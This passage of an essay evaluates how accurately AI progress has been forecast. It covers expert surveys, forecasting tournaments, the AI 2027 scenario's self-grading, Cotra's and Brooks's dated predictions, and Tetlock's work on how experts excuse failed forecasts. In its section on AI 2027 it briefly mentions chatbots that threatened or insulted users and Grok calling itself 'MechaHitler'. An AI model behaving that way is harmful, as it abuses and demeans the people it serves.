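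Asking for a probability rather than a year can change the answer. Experts asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty song chose ten years ahead, but the median answer was 27.5% when the question was how likely this was within ten years. Both questions are about the same point on the curve F(t), so the answers should agree. Levermore found that, across ten tasks, asking for a probability implied a later date for five, an earlier date for two and no change for three.

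A scorer can't remove this effect afterwards. If the same group can honestly give dates 77 years apart, its timing error on long-range questions mainly reflects the question's wording. The effect is smaller on narrow tasks, which are the only ones anyone has been able to score so far.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Grace's respondents had no reward for being right, but the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast risks to humanity and shorter-term developments that bear on them. Of these, 89 were experts in various fields and 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The participants discussed their forecasts in teams.

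By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its report on the 38. Three of the AI questions asked about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

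| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), gives median dates for an olympiad gold of 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters. The gold came in July 2025, so the signed timing errors are about −5 and −10 years.

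The olympiad happens once a year and has only six problems, so luck can affect when AI first wins gold. In 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the paper had included one more hard problem, AI might not have won gold that year. But *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 olympiad, so a harder 2025 paper could have reduced the forecast errors by only a year.

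A more serious limitation is that the olympiad question is among the 38 only because the event came early. Otherwise the question would have stayed open, like the tournament's question about the date of "advanced AI". The three benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they had fixed dates.

An earlier series of contests supports the benchmark results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

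The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Moving every predicted technology date earlier would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

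Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so the overall scores are weak evidence about forecasting in a fast-moving field. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

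Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that forecasts on long-range AI questions were sometimes inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 when the question called this "transformative AI". They gave only a 5% chance to growth that fast by 2100 when the question didn't use the term. The chance of an event by 2100 can't be lower than its chance by 2070. Hadshar also reports that only nine AI experts answered the tournament question on the date of advanced AI, and only five answered the one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed.

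### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. The website AI Digest invited its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. They were mostly junior and expected fast progress. Half thought AI would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
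|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% with OpenAI's new o3 model | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
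| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

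Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 70% to 87% of these ranges for the five benchmarks, depending on the benchmark, and within 58% of them for revenue.

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, so the question about it had no answer.

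Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance.

### Turning a score into a date

The benchmark forecasts are for the score on a given date. A forecaster who predicts 62% at the end of 2025 hasn't predicted when the score will reach 82% or any other level. If the actual score is 82%, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low, but calculating how many months too slow it was requires a growth curve.

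The Cybench score, for example, rose 47 points between the survey and the end of 2025. If those dates were exactly 12 months apart and the score rose in a straight line, it passed the forecast of 62%, a gain of 27 points, after 6.9 months, which is 5.1 months early. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve instead, slowing as they approach 100%. If the score followed a logistic curve, a common S-shape, it passed 62% after 6.2 months, which is 5.8 months early.

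The calculation can also be done in reverse, by extending the forecasters' path until it reaches 82%. They expected a gain of 27 points in a year, so a straight line reaches 82% after 20.9 months.

| Growth curve | When the actual score passed 62% | Signed timing error | When the forecast path reaches 82% | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.9 months | −5.1 months | 20.9 months | −8.9 months |
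| Logistic | 6.2 months | −5.8 months | 23.1 months | −11.1 months |

One forecast and one outcome therefore give four timing errors, from five to eleven months. Real scores jump when a company releases a new model, so with a record of releases, the first method could date exactly when AI passed 62% and wouldn't need the curve. The second method would still need it, because no record shows when the forecasters would have expected 82%.

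The top score on SWE-bench Verified had not reached the predicted 88% by the end of 2025, so the timing error was positive, but its size was still unknown. It was possible that no model would ever reach 88%. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the questions are flawed, and the models it had tested had together solved only 87%. If the highest achievable score is slightly below 88%, what first looked like a timing error will turn out to be a whether-error.

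### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel every month and paid its members according to their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which included 339 experts from AI research, economics, industry and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

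It happened within about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge and Claude settled a second prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof that independent mathematicians verified, as Williams reports.

On occurrence, the median expert was on the right side of 50% and got a Brier score of 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts scored below 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter scored above 0.49. One question is very little evidence about calibration, though, since events given a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

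We can learn almost nothing about the experts' timing skill from the outcome. 2040 was the question's horizon, not a predicted date, so the outcome doesn't show that the experts were 14 years too late. Suppose one expert spread the 60% evenly over the 15 years, at 4% a year, and another put it all in the first three years, at 20% a year. Both would answer "60% by 2040" and get the same score. If they had given their yearly probabilities, the when-part of the log score would have been −2.71 for the first and −1.10 for the second. We can't tell from the panel's answer which of the two the median expert resembles.

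The panel's answers to other questions are more informative about timing. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. The scores therefore overstate the jump in ability, but the forecast was still far too slow.

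Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the general public's median forecast of 3 hours.

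These misses are all in the same direction, as are those from the 2022 survey and the persuasion tournament, but they are not independent. They come from the same few years and largely share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models. They are good evidence that experts underestimated AI in this period, but weaker evidence that experts always will.

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have risen since it began. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question for the first time, asking how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts, to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, to 7.89. Because the question fixed the date at 2040, the experts may now expect the same developments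 sooner, or they may expect larger effects from developments on the old schedule. The update came before both proofs and did not include a new forecast for the prize problems.

In the same round, the institute also asked separately about whether and when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Experts gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, and the date, assuming that this happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance, a median date of 2050, and a middle range of 2039 to 2065.

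In the model F(t) = p × G(t), p is 0.8 up to 2100 and G reaches 0.5 in 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when G is 0.625, around 2057 or 2058 if G rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. As with Gordon and Helmer's 50% years, the delay of about seven years comes from doubt about whether the event will happen.

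## AI scenarios and personal predictions, scored

Surveys and tournaments combine many people's answers, but when one author or small group publishes dated predictions, a reader can follow each one from its original wording to its grade. The weakness is that forecasters usually grade their own predictions.

### How AI 2027 got a grade of 65%

The February 2026 grade for *AI 2027* compares the state of AI at the end of 2025 with the scenario, combining measures that moved at very different speeds. One of the slowest was the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. AI Futures Project had predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about 0.19 times the predicted pace.

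*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, graded the same prediction much more favourably. It credited Opus 4.1 with 80%, which would make the pace 0.62. The two graders evidently used different scores for the same model. It also noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on 29 September, and called this remarkably close to the target and only a month late. But 82% was still short of the target, and a month is a substantial delay for a prediction made in April about the summer.

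OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted, reaching an annualised total of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that valuation had scored 44% and that the average of valuation and revenue was 80%, so revenue alone must have scored about 116%. A few months after the grading, Lifland judged that valuation was about on trend. Valuations jump when investors agree on a new price, so this part of the grade can more than double in a few months.

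The way of combining the measures also matters, because each average gives different dates for the scenario's takeoff.

| Multiplier | Basis | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category figure | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline grade | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

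The same evidence from 2025 therefore gives dates for superintelligence almost a year and a half apart.

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. It put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging, and used about 75% to calculate new dates. Part of the rise from 65% to 75% came from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench one, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The rise therefore does not by itself show that AI sped up, though dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating current speed.

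Neither grade measures the accuracy of the group's own central forecasts, because the scenario's timeline was faster than some of them. For example, when *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI coder was 2030.

### A low starting point that looks like slow progress

The lowest grade, 17%, was for progress on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The scenario has uplift reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026, meaning that this research goes 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mainly reflected things less directly related to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

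Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the 17% came mostly from a revised starting estimate. After they published the scenario, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

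To see how this produces a low grade, suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario started at an uplift of 1.3 and predicted 1.6 by the day of grading. The group now believes that uplift actually started at 1.1 and has reached 1.35. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 from the original start, which is 17% of the predicted rise of 0.3, but by 0.25 from the revised start, which is 83%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that the 17% is not a pace, but the lower starting point still delays later events. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months and started at half the assumed level, every later milestone would come five months late. By contrast, if progress really ran at 17% of the predicted pace, a one-year wait would become almost six years. A grader should therefore report an error in the starting level as a fixed delay and leave it out of the multiplier.

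The data are too poor to settle how fast uplift is rising. Nobody can observe it directly, and Lifland called the figure an educated guess. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but AI Futures Project notes that this implies a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project said only that the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

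### One multiplier for events that may never come

A multiplier suits quantities that are already rising, such as revenue, but *AI 2027* also predicts political decisions, such as the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. As far as the group could tell, this had not happened by August 2026. A multiplier of 0.75 moves the predicted date to December 2026 and one of 0.65 moves it to March 2027, but neither is evidence about what the Chinese government will decide. The prediction is censored, and progress on benchmarks can't show whether it is late or wrong.

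Other statements in the scenario can be scored only as right or wrong, not by the speed of progress. One was that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without prompting. AI Futures Project lists a possible counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but is unsure whether to count it because users had partly prompted the behaviour.

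The takeoff is the most important predicted event that may never happen. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that the first does not imply the second. Second Thoughts similarly argued that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and people who expect a slower, messier process make much the same predictions until AI is already very capable. Lifland thought that useful evidence would appear before then but would take care to interpret. Even so, the group guessed in February that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

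On either view, progress at 65% or even 100% of the predicted pace in 2025 is only weak evidence that the takeoff will happen. In August one member of the group gave full automation of coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it happens later or never.

The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow it down, the forecasts become void rather than wrong, so they cannot be scored as predictions of what will happen.

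### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by 31 December 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), scored all ten predictions on 13 August.

| Area | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
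|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not done |
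| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games and game design were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track.

A simple count supports that estimate only if less clear successes are included. The ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by 13 August, so a steady pace would have produced three. There were two clear successes by then, a third fewer than expected. Including the probable visual novel and the mathematics paper raises the count to four, a third more than expected.

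The forecast that AI would write the mathematics paper "from scratch" shows why the count is uncertain. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in the preceding months, but several people told Cotra that AI could not yet explain its research well enough. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when making the forecast. The matrix multiplication result in November left little doubt that AI can produce mathematics of this quality, but it does not show whether AI can write a publishable paper without help.

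Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, did much of the grading. For the birthday party, Fable's answer was that AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it, and Sol's was that it had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but marked the result as unclear. A model's first answer was not reliable enough to use as a grade. Fable at first answered that AI had achieved the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

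The August score is provisional because the deadline is 31 December. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect one of the five easier tasks to fail and one of the five harder ones to succeed, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. If the year had ended in August, Cotra would have scored 0.22 on either the strict or the generous count. Three of the easier tasks had not happened on the strict count, while the generous count reduced that to two but included a harder task that had happened.

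At least one of Cotra's forecasts for measurable quantities also turned out too low. In January 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time were ones that take a human expert about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the software forecasts much too conservative.

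For 2025, Cotra had erred in the other direction, overestimating progress on nearly all the benchmarks, so the 2026 errors are not evidence of a lasting bias in Cotra's benchmark forecasts. Cotra underestimated annualised AI revenue for 2025, predicting about $17 billion when the outcome was about $30.5 billion.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, and 5% to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. In August Cotra declined to raise such probabilities just because the smaller milestones had come early. One reason was that Cotra had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. The *AI 2027* multiplier has the same problem.

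### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. "BY 2031" means that something will happen by that year, and "NET 2032" means no earlier than that year. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which Brooks takes to mean not before 2050.

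For scoring, "NET 2032" (no earlier than 2032) is a prediction that the event will not occur by 31 December 2031. It is wrong only if the event happens before 2032, and equally correct if the event comes in 2033, in 2090 or never. Despite its wording, then, a NET date makes no testable claim that the event will ever happen. A BY date predicts that it will. A NET date and a BY date together give a window, and the prediction is wrong if the event happens before the window opens or has not happened by the time it closes.

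Brooks (2019) recognised the problem in his first review. He planned to mark correct predictions in green, but said he might change some NET dates to pale blue, for "too optimistic", if the event still had not happened years later.

The newest edition illustrates how much safer a NET date is. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions in mid-2026, between six and eighteen months early. Six were NET dates, and he judged all six correct. The seventh, the only prediction that something would happen, was that space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. It failed after one of the two companies in the business paused its flights for two years while the other was still building new vehicles.

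Most of the early verdicts seem likely to hold. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

In a related prediction from 2018, Brooks said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely and that gig workers go out to close doors left open by passengers. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing" and still wants to count his predictions about them as accurate. His objection has some basis, because his 2019 review explicitly excluded remote operation. But he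 now accepts services with remote help when scoring his 50-city prediction. By that standard, the 2032 prediction failed more than six years before its date.

Brooks also credits himself with predicting that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He says large language models fit, and admits he was lucky with the date. But his original wording was the next big thing "beyond deep learning". He explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that language models are built on deep networks with many more layers, so on a strict reading the event has not yet happened.

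Nineteen entries remain open, and only two are predictions that something will happen. One is that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, a prediction Brooks says is in grave danger. The other is that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040, to which he added "I hope!".

The rapid progress of AI in 2026 has hardly tested the open entries, because most of them need a robot, a vehicle or a spacecraft. Three concern machine minds:

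- An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, in which no day repeats another, will come no earlier than 2030. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, as Planned Obsolescence reports. This shows that AI can keep pursuing a goal for months, but Brooks named no test for the level of a mouse.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will come no earlier than 2048. Language models far exceed dogs at most intellectual tasks, but they don't have the body that the prediction requires.
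- A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans will not come in Brooks's lifetime. This is probably the entry most at risk from language models. They can discuss both subjects at length, and people will disagree about whether that counts as having a "real idea" of them.

Brooks judged in January 2026 that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Most of his "no earlier than" (NET) dates were correct, but they can still have been too optimistic because many of the events are nowhere in sight. The five predictions he made in 2025 avoid part of this problem because, as he explains, they are about whether things will happen in the next ten years, not when. One is that the dexterity of robot hands in use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands.

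### The State of AI Report's one-year predictions

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, of which 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Many were about unusual events, for which 48% could be a good result.

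The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict. The reasons, listed in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), show that some predictions were scored generously as hits. One prediction was that small hybrid models would match the best image classifier with ten times fewer parameters, but the model cited scored 89.53% against 90.88%, with only about five times fewer. Another required an AI-generated song to reach the top ten of the main US chart or a Spotify hits list, and part of the evidence was a song that reached number 27 in Germany. A third was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips, and a later edition broadened this to "acquires or builds". Counting these three as misses would lower the share of full hits to 43%.

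State of AI Report says the misses have "timing, more than direction" in common. If so, most of the 23 should have come true later. The scorecard does not record what happened after each verdict, but comparing its wording with later events shows that seven clearly did.

| Prediction | Due | What happened later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes part of the US–China trade war | 2019 | Chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022 | About 3 years |
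| A drug discovered with machine learning gets positive trial results | 2019 | Insilico Medicine reported them for a lung drug in 2024 | About 5 years |
| A major AI company substantially changes its governance | 2020 | OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation in 2025 | At most 5 years |
| Chinese and European defence AI start-ups raise over $100 million in a year | 2021 | Germany's Helsing alone raised over €100 million in November 2021 | About a month |
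| Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of research on general AI | 2022 | Anthropic was one of the leading laboratories by 2024 | At most 2 years |
| An AI chip start-up closes or sells for under half its last valuation | 2023 | SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024 | About 1 year |
| A group spends over $1 billion on training one model | 2024 | Brooks put training costs in the billions by January 2026 | Under 2 years |

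Four more predictions are arguable. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML took years longer than predicted to approach a value of $500 billion. SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore might fulfil a prediction of a "wave of consolidation" among chip start-ups, although State of AI Report says the consolidation never closed. The other two, about lenders financing AI chips and about self-improving agents, are too loosely worded to judge.

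Between 7 and 11 of the 23 misses (30% to 48%) later came true, so timing explains a large share of the misses, but probably not most of them so far. With the seven clear cases added to the 33 hits, 40 of the 69 predictions (58%) have come fully true, either on time or late.

The share of misses that later came true may still rise, because newer misses have had less time to do so. Of the 11 misses from the 2018 to 2021 editions, five clearly came true later, compared with two of the 12 from later editions. The three newest misses were judged only in 2026. But some other misses got the direction wrong. For example, the report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Another prediction can never come true as worded, because it set a target for the share of new software projects using the programming framework JAX as measured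 by Papers with Code, a website that closed in 2025.

The forecasters did better on technology than on deals and governments. A July 2026 analysis of the editions up to 2024, which counted partial hits as half, gave predictions about industry 75% and those about research 63%. The investment and geopolitics categories both scored 38%, but they had only four predictions each.

### Who graded the predictions, and which way they erred

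| Record | Grader | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, which wrote it | Expected progress too soon |
| Cotra's tasks for 2026 | Cotra, with two AI models | Expected progress too late |
| Brooks's predictions from 2018 | Brooks | Expected events slightly too soon, in his view |
| State of AI Report | The report's authors | Expected some events too soon |

All four graded themselves, but each published enough detail for others to check the grades. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo and an interviewer went through his 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026, including the parts that had not come true.

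*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's grading of the essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted very rapid AI progress. It marks his prediction of human-level AI by 2027 as "open" and his prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "pending". It does not count AI revenue as a success, because the essays' rough figure was about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate of actual revenue was about $60 billion.

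The direction of error partly reflects how each author worded the predictions. A "no earlier than" (NET) date can fail only if the event comes early, whereas a one-year deadline can record only lateness, because an event that comes sooner than expected counts as a hit. For example, State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) notes that an open model beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests within three months of the prediction. The forecasters may have expected that to take most of the year, but scoring the prediction as a hit doesn't show that error.

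Whether progress looks faster or slower than predicted also depends on how much the author expected. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI could complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. A central path for *AI 2027* had AI completing tasks five times as long (120 hours, or about three working weeks) 80% of the time. Progress between the two forecasts would be faster than Cotra predicted and slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so their opposite errors are consistent.

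## What a missed deadline shows about whether the event will come

Forecasters who miss a date often keep the prediction and change the date. The State of AI Report, for example, attributed its misses mainly to timing, though fewer than half of those predictions had come true by late 2026. Nobody can check this explanation on the day a deadline passes, because the event may still happen later. But a forecaster can work out how much the miss should lower the chance that the event will ever happen.

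### How experts explain a missed date

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the American psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from political experts over almost twenty years, and on how the experts reacted when events proved them wrong. Collins writes in a summary titled *Expert Political judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. For each question they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Their forecasts were barely better than giving each outcome an equal share of the points.

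Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. He compared how far each group changed its beliefs with the change Bayes' theorem required, given how probable the outcome was under each rival view. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved 59% of the required distance after a wrong forecast and hedgehogs 19%, with some hedgehogs becoming more confident. After a correct forecast, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

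An invented example shows the combined effect of these habits. An expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives a reform a 90% chance of happening within five years, while a rival theory gives it 30%. The reform does not happen. A second forecast with the same probabilities then succeeds.

| Confidence in the theory | Bayes' theorem | Typical fox | Typical hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
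| After the failed forecast | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| After the successful forecast | 63% | 69% | 85% |

One failure and one success should leave the expert less sure than before, but the hedgehog ends up more sure.

Tetlock's book lists seven defences that experts used to protect their views. For example, experts said that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong, which Tetlock calls "off on timing". Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did. Experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

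Many experts called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none said the same for other people who had predicted something that did not happen, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock's 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, found that experts accepted claims that history had nearly gone another way when these protected their forecasts, and rejected them when they threatened their explanations of the past. Giving partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments closed their gap with foxes.

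### When the excuse is right

Some predicted events miss their deadline and happen later. In 1988 Tetlock asked forecasters how likely 21 countries and groups were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, once the last outcomes were known in 2022. None of the 21 had met the definition by 1993. India and Pakistan met it in 1998, and North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006. Anyone who had expected these three to become nuclear powers within five years could fairly say that only the timing was wrong.

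The other 18 had still not done so in 2022. Someone who had expected Iraq or Libya to declare by 1993 could have offered the same excuse that year, when the record looked the same for all 21. The excuse proved correct for three candidates, but nearly thirty years later nothing supported it for the rest.

### How far the probability should fall

In the model F(t) = p × G(t), p is the chance that the event ever happens and G(t) is the share of that chance due by time t. If nothing has happened by t, either the event will come later, which had a probability of p(1 − G(t)), or it will never come, which had a probability of 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pG(t). The chance that the event will ever happen is now

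p(1 − G(t)) / (1 − pG(t))

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 90% chance that an event will ever happen (p = 0.9), and it hasn't happened yet. If the forecaster had put half of that probability on dates that have now passed, the chance that the event will ever happen falls to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If the forecaster had put 80% of it on those dates, the chance falls to 0.18/0.28, or 64%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 that the event will happen. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the share of arrivals not yet due. When 80% were due, that share is 0.2, so the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, which is again a 64% chance.

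| Starting chance that it ever happens | 50% already due | 80% already due | 95% already due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |
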